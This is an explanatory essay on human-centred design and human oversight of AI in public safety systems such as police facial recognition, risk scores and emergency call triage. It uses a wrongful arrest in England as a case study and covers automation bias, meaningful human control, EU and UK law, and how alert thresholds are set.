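# Human-centred AI design for public safety systems and human agency in automated decisions

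## What public safety systems decide, and what control and agency mean

A public safety system is a computer system whose output helps decide whom to stop, detain, protect, investigate or send help to. Police forces use such systems to match faces, courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, emergency call centres to rank calls, and child-protection hotlines to sort reports of abuse. A reviewer, such as an officer, judge, call handler or social worker, usually checks the output before anyone acts on it. The person affected is the suspect, defendant, victim, caller, parent or child whom the decision is about. Human-centred design means designing a system around the needs, limits and rights of both reviewers and the people affected, and testing it with them. Much of the debate about these systems is about whether the reviewer really controls what happens, and what the person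 affected can do about the decision.

### From a photograph to an arrest

In January 2026 two police officers in Southampton, England, arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. Choudhury had never been there. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, traced the arrest to a face search by Thames Valley Police, the force investigating the burglary.

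Every force in England and Wales runs searches of this kind, and the Home Office describes the process in its guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). Investigators send a picture of an unknown suspect, in this case from CCTV, to a trained operator. The operator runs it against the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs, the pictures police take of people they arrest. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, explains that the software reduces each face to a numerical template and scores how alike two templates are. It then returns a list of the closest faces, and the operator decides whether any of them matches the suspect. If one does, an investigating officer also reviews the match, makes further checks and decides what to do.

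The officers in this case decided that Choudhury was the man in the footage. Hampshire Constabulary, his local force, arrested him and took him into custody even though he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary. He was held for nearly ten hours, most of it waiting for interviewers from Thames Valley, and was released at about 2 a.m. By his account, the man in the footage looked ten years younger and had no beard.

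A Thames Valley spokesperson apologised for the distress, denied that the arrest was unlawful and attributed it to the officers' "own visual assessment" of the two faces. The force had also conceded to Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". Both statements can be true, since the officers could only assess a face that the software had shown them.

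Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month. Nobody knows how many end with the wrong person in a cell. Wilding (2026), in *The rise of facial recognition policing*, points out that the known cases are the ones that reached a lawyer, and that others may never have learned how police came to suspect them. (Wilding works for Liberty Investigates, whose parent organisation, Liberty, has fought police facial recognition in court.)

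### What the machines produce

A face match is one of five kinds of output that public safety systems commonly give a reviewer.

| Output | What the machine does | Usual reviewer | What an error can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Ranks stored records by likeness to an image or trace | Trained operator, then investigator | The arrest of a lookalike |
| Risk score | Estimates how likely a future event is, such as rearrest or repeated abuse | Judge or social worker | Needless detention, or a child left in danger |
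| Alarm | Flags an event or pattern as it happens | Patrol officer or control room | A stop without cause, or an emergency nobody attends |
| Call priority | Orders the queue for help | Call handler or dispatcher | An ambulance that comes too late |
| Drafted text | Writes a report or summary from a recording or notes | The officer or social worker who signs it | A false statement in a case file |

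The kinds overlap. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, so it produces both a match and an alarm. Another police tool, which Wilding uncovered, analyses licence-plate readings to flag drivers on "suspicious" journeys.

They also differ in how far a reviewer can check them. An investigator with a face match can find out whether the man was in Milton Keynes that day. A judge cannot check a risk score this way because it predicts something that has not happened, and if the judge detains the defendant, nobody will ever learn whether he would have offended. A wrong call priority is hard for control room staff to spot because every call still gets an answer, even if some get it later. Drafted text influences the reviewer through its wording and what it leaves out. More generally, a system that filters and orders information steers what people notice before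 they choose anything, as Comes (2026) describes in *Sensemaking AI*.

Except for those that draft text, most of these systems compute a score and raise an alert or make a recommendation if it reaches a threshold. A false alert flags a person or event that the system was not meant to detect. A missed case is one the system should have flagged but did not, such as a wanted man who walks past a camera without triggering an alert. Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alerts, and raising it does the opposite. No setting removes both kinds of error, and in British policing the police choose the setting.

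The number of false alerts also depends on the base rate, which is how common the target is among all the cases the system examines. Almost nobody on a shopping street is on the watchlist, so even a tiny error rate per face can produce many false alerts. This does not always happen. POST reports that only 10 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were false.

For searches like the one that found Choudhury, the base rate is how often the culprit's photograph is in the database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test by the National Physical Laboratory reports that the software returned a correct match in over 99% of searches, but this covers only searches where there was a correct match to find. If police have never photographed the burglar, every face the software returns belongs to somebody else. Wilding and Booth report that in the same testing, at certain settings,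 the software produced false positives for 4.0% of Asian faces and 5.5% of black faces, against 0.04% of white ones. The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm, which it says can run at settings without significant differences of this kind.

### Human-centred design

The main reference for human-centred design is ISO 9241-210, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) confirmed as current in 2025. It covers the whole life of an interactive system. The reference entry *ISO-9241-210* (driftsys) lists its four activities: understanding the context of use, specifying user requirements, producing design solutions, and evaluating them against the requirements. Designers repeat this cycle. The previous standard (ISO, 1999) already included iteration among its principles, along with the active involvement of users and an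 appropriate division of work between people and technology.

For a face search, the first activity is to find out who handles a match, from the operator at a desk to the arresting officer in another county, and what pressure they are under. The team might then require that nobody can pass on a match without seeing the date of the photograph. They build this feature, watch investigators use it on realistic cases, and change it if the investigators click past the date.

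In the draft of a companion standard, ISO describes human-centred design as an approach that "focuses specifically on making systems usable", but a man arrested after a search tool finds him is not a user of that tool. The tool could pass every usability test with investigators and still serve him badly. The design cycle suits a public safety system only if the team counts the people affected as part of the context of use and writes requirements for them too.

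Researchers have long studied how to divide work between people and machines. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale of ten levels of automation, on which more control for the computer means less for the person. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

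Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects that trade-off and plots automation and human control on separate axes. A piano has little automation and leaves everything to the player. An airbag is highly automated and gives the driver no control, because no driver could react in time. For complex and poorly understood tasks, Shneiderman wants both to be high, as in surgical robots, which do a great deal automatically and let the surgeon cut more precisely than an unaided hand could. He also warns against too much automation and too much human control. Boeing's 737 MAX had too much automation. Its flight-control software relied on a single sensor, the manual did not mention the software, and pilots had no training in how to override it. Too much human control lets people make fatal mistakes that a simple interlock would have prevented.

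Shneiderman's examples show that high automation and high control can go together, but not how often they do. The overview *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) still presents his framework, with over-automation and over-control as distinct risks. Comes reviews 101 articles on human-centred AI and objects that such research assumes idealised situations and neglects time pressure, high stakes and moral dilemmas. Those pressures and dilemmas are normal in a custody suite or an emergency control room.

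As designed, the British face search has the combination Shneiderman recommends, high automation with high human control. Software compares one face with millions, and either of two trained people can reject the result. This process still led to Choudhury's arrest, so human control must require more than people with the power to reject a result.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and notes that it still has no universally accepted definition. Later writers most often build on *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which two philosophers wrote with weapons in mind but intended to apply more widely. It sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control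 and applies them to the whole decision-making system, including its people and interfaces.

Under the first condition, tracking, the system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This means that it would behave differently if the facts or the reasons were different. Their example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without fail, but did so by tracking the snow in the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in a snowy field as a wolf.

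The Milton Keynes search fails the same test. If the burglar was somebody other than Choudhury, the software, the operator and the officers between them should have left Choudhury alone. The burglar was somebody else, and the police still arrested him. Gould (2026), who is Choudhury's lawyer and argues his side, lists facts in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that should have made the police hesitate: the distance, the absence of any conviction, and a photograph more than four years older than the crime. None of these facts proves Choudhury innocent, but each is a reason to look for other evidence first. The Home Office's rules treat a search result as intelligence, never evidence, and require investigators to "always seek additional corroborative lines of enquiry" before they act.

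The officers' visual assessment was a poor substitute because it repeated the comparison the software had just made. Two faces that an algorithm matches may well look alike to an investigator too. Calling Choudhury's employer would have tested the match against evidence other than his face.

A single wrongful arrest does not prove that the system as a whole fails to track reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a probabilistic tool will make errors, but they leave open how reliable it must be for a given purpose and whose reasons count. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, distinguish reasons close to the action from the more distant plans and values behind it. A system can respond perfectly to the close reasons and miss the distant ones. In a face search, the close reason is to find similar faces, which the software does very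 well. The distant reason is to arrest the burglar and leave everyone else alone, and for that the police depend on later checks.

Tracing, the second condition, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how a weapon can fail this condition when no single person has both kinds of understanding. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon.

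British face searching shows signs of the same split. The Home Office commissioned the tests, knew that the software wrongly returned people from some groups more often, and relied on trained staff to catch the errors. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, then reported in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that a match needs corroboration. A match does not meet the legal requirement for identification evidence, but roughly a third of officers in a Home Office survey were wrong or unsure about this, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. The survey reached only 13% of eligible database users, so the true share could be different.

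The investigating officers therefore answered for Choudhury's arrest, at least formally, because the force rested its defence on their judgement. It is unclear whether any of them knew how often the software errs, and for whom. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tracing should help prevent errors as well as assign blame, since a person who understands the machine and feels answerable for it has a motive to prevent the next error. An officer told Choudhury that facial recognition was already under review "at a strategic level", and so saw no need to raise his case for wider organisational learning.

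### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe the reviewer as in, on or out of the loop. A person is in the loop if the machine must wait for their approval before acting. A person on the loop watches a machine that acts by itself and can step in to stop it. A person out of the loop cannot intervene before the action takes effect. On Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, "in the loop" runs roughly up to level 5, "on the loop" is level 6, and "out of the loop" begins at level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the human.

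One reviewer can hold two of these positions at the same time. An officer beside a live facial recognition van is in the loop for every alert, because the officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach. But the officer is out of the loop for faces that raise no alert. The system blurs those faces and deletes their biometric data at once, so nobody will find out if one of them belonged to a wanted person.

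Being in the loop does not guarantee that a person has control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the example of someone whose only task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. This person has no control over the process, even though it cannot run without them.

Less extreme versions of this are common enough to have a name, automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. People who have seen a tool be right many times have some reason to trust it, so the bias need not involve laziness or blind faith. Designers have tried various remedies, with mixed results. Psychologists have measured the effect in experiments, but it is harder to establish in the field. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes a report by police inspectors,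 who found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on face searches, "which led to inappropriate investigative action". Choudhury's arrest fits the pattern, but officers can also misjudge a face without a computer.

In her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better automation does not solve this problem. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which are the hardest. The operator has to watch for rare failures, which people do badly over long periods, and then take over at the worst moment. Meanwhile, the operator's skills for taking over fade from lack of practice, because the machine does the daily work.

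Face searching closely fits her argument. Investigators once compared photographs by hand, and most pairs were obviously different people. Now the software discards the easy pairs and leaves the operator with the closest lookalikes among 19 million faces. A bigger database is likely to contain closer lookalikes, so the human check gets harder as the system grows. In one South Wales case, which Wilding also reports, police arrested a man who had come 32nd on a list of suggested matches, and later paid him damages.

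Attention also drifts most when people watch a machine for long stretches, so Baum and colleagues shift part of the control to rules that people set before the machine runs. They are writing about AI agents that take many steps without asking. Thresholds are also this kind of control, as is a standing rule that no one makes an arrest based on a match alone.

### Two kinds of agency

Agency is a person's ability to understand a decision, influence it and keep real choices open. Most writing on human control deals with the agency of the people who run the machine. Liu and Xu, for example, define it as the power to set a system's goals and to keep final authority over crucial choices. A reviewer can have both powers, but the agency of the person affected consists of knowing that a machine played a part, being able to put their side to someone who can change the outcome, and still having real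 choices in their life in the meantime.

The two can move in opposite directions, as in the dispute over the threshold for searches of the national database. Wilding reports that police forces knew lower thresholds made the software more likely to wrongly return women and people of colour as matches, but lobbied for them anyway because they wanted more potential matches. The forces argued that the bias posed little risk because human operators would make the final decision. From the reviewer's side, this is a sound case for more agency, since a longer list gives an investigator more leads and the investigator can still reject all of them.

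The same change means that strangers compare the people in the photographs with criminals more often. These people do not know about the search and have no say in it. Many have never been convicted of a crime. Choudhury was in the database because police had arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out, and had kept his photograph when they released him without charge. In January he could not contest the match because nobody told him about it. He found out a week later by filing a complaint. He sometimes needs security clearance for his work and now has two arrests to explain. Police also took a new custody photograph of him, so he fears that the software will pick him out again.

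## Deciding with users and affected people what the machine may do

Police forces lobbied over thresholds for face searches long after others had decided that software should search custody photographs. The people in the photographs had no part in either decision. A design team that wants to include them has to start before it has a tool in mind, by finding out how people currently make the decisions a tool might change.

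### Studying the work

Written procedures are a poor guide to how staff decide. Child-protection agencies in the United States have for decades used checklists that rate the danger to a child and suggest a response. Training allows workers to depart from the checklist when a family has strengths that offset the risk. But one worker quoted in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) admitted overriding it "all the time" to turn a ten-day response into an investigative one. The agency's old checklists therefore partly record what the worker wanted to happen next. A designer who knew only the manual would think they recorded how much danger children were in, and a model trained on them would learn the workers' preferences too.

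Researchers sit with staff during real decisions, note what they look up, whom they phone and what they skip, and interview them afterwards to help explain their choices. Above all, they look for information that staff lack when they decide. In Choudhury's case, the investigators already had a face and a name but no sign of whether he had been in Milton Keynes, and a more accurate matcher would not have given them one. Researchers also need to trace whom each kind of error harms, since a wrong match that wastes a few hours of an investigator's time can also put someone in a cell, as it did Choudhury.

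*Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews at an unnamed British agency that was working with four universities to build software for sifting large amounts of potentially distressing criminal material. A senior manager identified three teams that investigate the type of crime in question, and the researchers interviewed twelve of their members for up to an hour and a half each. The agency did not allow recordings, so one interviewer asked the questions while another took notes. Two researchers, one from software engineering and one from forensic psychology, separately extracted requirements from the notes and then settled their disagreements. After removing duplicates and anything outside the project's scope, they had 827 requirements.

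The investigators described an "enormous" volume of cases, existing tools that raised many false alerts, and the strain of looking at the material. They wanted speed, but one would rather wait longer for better accuracy, by which this investigator meant understanding context as a person does. They wanted a summary of reasons with each result, and one wanted the tool to show when it was unsure. Two chose ease of use as the most important quality.

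The investigators also expected to keep much of the work. They would interpret material that the software might misread, check its output, and update its categories as crime and government guidance changed. At least one wanted to be able to decide by hand regardless of the prediction. Nowack and colleagues conclude that full automation is very unlikely in this field. The interviews are good evidence of what these investigators would accept, but they cannot show how well the investigators would check the software's output. The design still relies on them to "identify and correct any cases of biased or unfair output".

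The researchers also discarded requirements that did not fit "predefined functionalities" or the time available, so someone had chosen an AI tool, and roughly what it would do, before the investigators gave their views. No suspects or victims took part. Secrecy partly explains this, since the researchers could not even publish which crime the tool is for. But an agency with such secrets could still consult security-cleared defence lawyers or victims' advocates, who know how a wrong flag affects someone.

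### Whether the people affected can refuse

Participatory design began in Scandinavia around the 1970s, when researchers sided with workers who wanted more power over workplace technology. The method has since spread, but it now gives participants much less power. Many projects consult people about the details of a system that an agency has already decided to adopt.

Stapleton and colleagues wanted to reopen that decision for predictive risk models, which use government records to estimate how likely a family is to harm a child. They ran seven online workshops with 35 people, of whom 14 were parents with experience of the child welfare system and 20 had worked or trained in child social work, with some overlap. Two workshops were for parents only, so that nobody had to speak in front of a caseworker. The researchers explained how the models work, asked what an ideal system for protecting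 children would aim for, and had each participant write down at least four ideas for changing the models or the system around them.

Of the 32 people who answered a survey question on whether current models would lead to better outcomes, 19 disagreed and only five agreed. Parents feared that the models would draw more families into investigations. One mother had called a domestic violence hotline for help and ended up under investigation, with her child removed. She expected that she would have to fight a model as well: "now you're gonna have to fight this computer system". Caseworkers worried that they would be blamed if they departed from a score and a child then died.

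Participants suggested many uses for the data, often to examine the agency itself. The head of a private agency said that if a family has had six cases, the records show six times the system failed to help. Others proposed a tool to advise teachers and other people legally required to report suspected abuse on when *not* to report. Some wanted no new technology and asked instead for smaller caseloads, decisions by teams, or the money to be paid directly to families. A few disagreed and thought a model could curb individual workers' biases while larger reforms were under way.

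Stapleton and colleagues recruited for the workshops through their own contacts and an organisation for parents, excluded anyone under 18, and reached one former foster youth and one adoptee. They therefore heard a lot from people who suffer when an agency intervenes wrongly and very little from people who suffered because it did not intervene. A team designing a hotline tool would need to hear from both groups.

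Participants in the workshops were free to reject the models outright, but no agency had to act on their rejection. Stapleton and colleagues could ask such an open question because they worked without any agency, and they admit that agencies therefore have no reason to listen. In an earlier project, in 2019, Anna Brown and colleagues worked with an agency that was developing a model. This gave participants a better chance of influencing the model, but the questions were about particular design choices. The clearest refusal that Stapleton and colleagues mention happened outside a design workshop, when parents and teachers in St Paul, Minnesota, organised against an algorithm meant to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system, and blocked it.

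A team that invites affected people should therefore tell them in advance what they can change and who has to act on what they say. If they can change only the screen layout, they may prefer to spend their time organising collectively. Official standards require little such involvement. Under the Australian Government's *Statement 10*, which sets out a human-centred approach for its agencies, agencies "must" define human oversight but "should" involve users in the design, and those users need not include the people the decisions are about.

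### Dividing the task

If the project goes ahead, the team has to decide which parts of the work the machine will do. To help with this choice, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 splitting a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, using Sheridan's ten-level scale for the choice and similar low-to-high scales for the others. A person can make the final choice from information that a machine has already selected and interpreted, so asking whether "the decision" is automated is too crude.

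When a man calls emergency services because his wife has collapsed, software can gather information by locating his phone and transcribing what he says. Locating the phone is a good candidate for high automation because the handler can confirm the address with him in a few seconds. Transcription needs more care because a bad line or an unfamiliar accent can garble the words "not breathing", and the later stages may depend on the transcript. The handler therefore has to keep listening to the caller.

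A second program might then analyse the words and sounds and estimate the chance of cardiac arrest. The handler can check this estimate immediately by asking whether the woman's chest is rising. High automation is therefore tolerable here, provided the handler still asks when the estimate is low.

Choosing the priority is harder. At level 2 the screen would show every priority category, and at level 4 it would recommend one. At level 5 the system would send an ambulance once the handler approved, and at level 6 it would send one unless the handler objected within a set time. A good reason to keep a person involved is that when two callers need the last free ambulance, ranking them requires a judgement about values as well as a prediction. But in a cardiac arrest, every second spent waiting for approval reduces the patient's chance of survival. One compromise is to let the software raise a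 call's priority by itself but require a person to lower it. This protects against the worst error for the woman in the kitchen, but it also sends more ambulances on false alerts while somebody else waits. A control room that adopts the rule needs to count both the errors it prevents and the delays it causes.

In this example, acting means alerting the crew and sending them a route. Once someone has decided the priority, software can do this and inform the handler afterwards, which is level 7. Staff can recall an ambulance sent in error, but the time already spent is lost.

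Parasuraman and his colleagues would judge a division of work between people and software first by its effect on the people doing the work, including their workload, their grasp of the situation and the skills they might lose. They would then consider how reliable the automation is and what harm its errors cause. For risky and unpredictable work, they were wary of high automation at the stage of choosing what to do. Their criteria include little about the caller. If the software transcribes some callers' speech badly, those callers bear the effects of an error that starts at the first stage and may carry through all the others. A team will probably miss this error unless it tests the software with them.

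Opinions also differ on how much of an expert's judgement to build into the machine. Santoro, in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?*, argues that designers should build in as much as they can. He reasons that if responders pick out a suspicious van by its movements, timing and location, these cues are systematic enough for a model to apply more consistently than people under pressure. He gives examples but no data. The investigators whom Nowack and colleagues interviewed say that offenders keep changing their methods, so a tactic for detecting crime may work once and then fail. This is a reason for caution, because somebody would need to notice when the cues built into a model had stopped working.

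### What the law allows

The law rules out some of these divisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The GDPR covers bodies such as ambulance services and child-protection agencies.

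A separate EU law of 2016, the Law Enforcement Directive, covers police forces and criminal courts. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions and provides safeguards. The only safeguard that every such law must include is the right to human intervention. Article 11 does not itself guarantee people the chance to give their view and contest the outcome, whereas the GDPR does when it permits automated decisions by contract or consent. Article 11 also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health.

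The EU's AI Act has also banned some uses of AI outright since February 2025. Nobody may use AI that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime, although police may use AI to support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The Act bans building face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or CCTV. It also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. These exceptions require a national law and, except in urgent cases, prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority.

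Many other public safety systems, including those that rank emergency calls, count as "high-risk" under the Act. Article 14 requires their designers to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) observes that a person's mere presence does not satisfy the article, which requires the ability to override. If a system identifies people by their faces or other biometrics, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police from this rule as disproportionate.

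Article 14 does not yet apply to these systems. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products covered by EU safety law, it will apply from 2 August 2028.

Britain, by contrast, has loosened its restrictions on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the UK's version of Article 22 and the equivalent rules for police. It generally permits significant decisions made solely by machine, as long as the person affected receives information about the decision and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The older kind of restriction still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone. A system that ordered arrests by face match alone would therefore need explicit consent or authority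 in law. Police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

Under the British Act, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". The Act does not specify exactly how much a person must do for their involvement to be meaningful, though ministers can add detail by regulation.

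### When the score is the decision

An obvious way to avoid rules about solely automated decisions is to put a person at the end of the process. The EU Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as SCHUFA, made this harder.

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what it held about her, it gave her the score and described its method broadly, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this arrangement. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA had no duty to explain the logic behind the score, and the lender could not explain that logic because it did not know it.

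The CJEU closed the gap by treating the score itself as the automated decision whenever somebody else "draws strongly" on it. As Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, explains, this depended on a finding of fact: in almost all cases an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so that nobody has to invoke it first, according to the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

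If a hotline investigated nearly every family above a certain score, then by the same reasoning the body that produces the score would be making the decision, even if social workers signed the forms, and it would need a law authorising it to do so. This extrapolates from a case about credit. Police scores fall under Article 11, and British courts do not have to follow the ruling. Still, the ruling gives any agency a reason to find out how often its reviewers depart from the score. A low figure would not prove that they rubber-stamp, because careful reviewers would also agree with an accurate tool most of the time.

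### Bridges and the officer who checks

The English case most directly relevant to human checking is *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales* (2020), which concerned live facial recognition. South Wales Police scanned the face of Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, in December 2017 and again at a protest in March 2018. He lost in the High Court but won in the Court of Appeal, which held that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and that the force's data protection assessment was deficient. The court also found that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies might discriminate.

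The force did not know whether its software made more mistakes with women or with people from ethnic minorities. The Court of Appeal did not think it was enough that an officer looked at every alert before anyone acted. People misidentify faces too, as judges in criminal trials have long warned juries. More fundamentally, the public sector equality duty is about how an authority reaches its decisions. Goudie (2020), in *PSED*, summarises the court's reasons for caring about process, which are that it tends to produce better-informed decisions, makes authorities accountable whatever the outcome, and forces them to think about policies that only look neutral. An officer comparing two pictures on a street does not achieve these aims, because the officer sees one alert at a time, after the force has already decided to use the software, and cannot tell whether it wrongly picks out one group more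 than another.

Goulding (2021), in *Bridges v South Wales Police*, notes that the force had neither information from the manufacturer nor proper tests of its own, and concludes that a public body cannot meet the duty by pointing to a lack of evidence. (Goulding works for Liberty, the campaign group that supported Bridges.) Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, present the case as a dispute over whether the government or the person affected must test an algorithm for bias. The court put the burden on the government, which has the access and money needed for testing.

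The judgment did not find that the software was biased. It offers limited protection, because a police force that tests its software, finds a disparity and seriously considers what to do may have met the equality duty even if it keeps using the software.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) generalises the court's doubt about one human check. Green collected 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Fourteen stress that staff can use their discretion and override the machine. Seven require human input to be "meaningful", without defining the word. All of them rest on the assumption that people can catch a machine's mistakes, but Green argues that the evidence is mostly against it.

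People who work with algorithms tend to follow bad advice and discard good advice. In a trial of live facial recognition in London, police judged matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges departed from risk scores, they often did so to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing. They were also often harsher to black defendants than to white defendants with the same score. Explanations of the output did not reliably help and sometimes increased trust in wrong answers. Training reduced automation bias but did not remove it.

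Green also claims that ineffective oversight does harm because it makes a bad tool look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts rearrest, when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence is useless, and if it is allowed to change some, the court needed to ask whether it was good enough to do so. The court avoided that question by relying on the judge's discretion.

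Oversight also determines who takes the blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a face match, the police chief blamed the investigation rather than the facial recognition. Thames Valley Police gave much the same defence after Choudhury's arrest. Officers in both cases could have done better, but they had not chosen the software or the conditions in which they used it.

Some of this evidence is dated. On the Metropolitan Police's recent figures, an officer who believed every live alert would nearly always be right. But the general problem remains. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed knee injuries from scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. That figure is a share of errors, so it does not show whether the clinicians made fewer errors overall with AI than without it.

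*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) offers the most useful reply to Green, accepting most of his evidence but disputing what follows from it. It argues that to oversee a machine effectively, a person needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the system and the situation, the self-control to act on their own judgement, and intentions that fit the role. An exhausted reviewer lacks the self-control, and one who mainly wants to avoid blame has the wrong intentions. On this view, studies of people who lack one of these things cannot show that oversight is hopeless. The investigators in Choudhury's case had the power to reject the match but may have lacked the knowledge. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that an organisation can spread oversight over several people and levels instead of relying on one person at the end, and can treat it as one layer of protection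 among others. The organisation should count the harm that human intervention causes as well as the harm it prevents.

Green's own evidence is consistent with this reply. He cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff managed to override many of its errors. People can therefore sometimes correct a tool's errors, but only trials of the person and the machine together can establish whether they do so in a given place. The reply is weaker against his point about legitimacy. Even a perfect reviewer only ensures that a tool works as intended, and the parents in Stapleton's workshops who feared more surveillance objected to the purpose itself.

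The remaining dispute is largely over who has to prove what, and Green has the better case. He wants an agency to show, before it adopts a tool, that the tool suits the decision and that people can oversee it, using experiments on the staff who would use it. He does not want to remove people from decisions. The case for leaving the machine out is stronger when a decision calls for more individual judgement and the algorithm is less trustworthy. Bridges already requires British authorities to do part of what Green proposes, because they must look for bias before they rely on a reviewer to catch it. None of the policies Green surveyed required tests of people and algorithms together before use.

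Green proposes that the agency then publish its case and submit it to the public or an elected body for approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must report on how they would use a technology and what effects it would have. The council discusses the report at a public meeting and can refuse to approve the technology.

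## Setting the alert threshold and the number of cases people must check

After a council or a police chief approves a system, somebody still has to choose its alert threshold. Depending on that threshold, the same software can lead to hardly any mistaken stops or several an hour.

### The price of a lower threshold

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measured the trade-off between missed cases and false alerts for one live facial recognition system. In 2022, police cameras in London and Cardiff filmed 401 actors, extras and police cadets as they walked past repeatedly among the ordinary crowd. The laboratory replayed the video through Corsight's software, once with these participants on the watchlist to count missed cases, and once with only other people on it to count false alerts.

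At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the software recognised a listed volunteer 89% of the time. With 18,000 photographs on the watchlist, the laboratory would expect it to wrongly flag about one passer-by in 5,700. At a threshold of 45, the software recognised a listed volunteer 94% of the time, but the expected rate of false alerts rose to one passer-by in 830.

Suppose that 4,750 people walk past each hour, as on one of the test days in Oxford Street, and that one of them is on the watchlist. Lowering the threshold from 55 to 45 would then find one more person on the watchlist about every 22 hours, and add about 110 false alerts in the same time.

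Whether that is worth it depends on who is wanted and what happens to the 110. Corsight's president similarly says in Biometric Update's *Essex police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* that the operator of a shopping mall with 40 million visitors a year wants only near-certain alerts, while police chasing an armed murderer would look at weaker ones.

Decision theory can make the judgement explicit. Let M be the harm of missing a wanted person, F the harm of a false alert, and p the probability that a match is right. An alert does less expected harm than no alert when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M). Someone who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alert should therefore want an alert whenever the match has more than a 10% chance of being right. The similarity score is different from this probability, because a score of 55 is less likely to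 mean a correct match on a street where few wanted people walk.

A laboratory can estimate p, but it cannot determine how many innocent people police should be allowed to stop to find one missing child or one person who skipped a court date. M also falls on victims of crime, who suffer from the misses, while F falls on passers-by, who suffer from the false alerts. The police who set the threshold mainly notice lost leads and extra work. This is a good reason to have a named person sign for the threshold, with the expected misses and false alerts written beside it.

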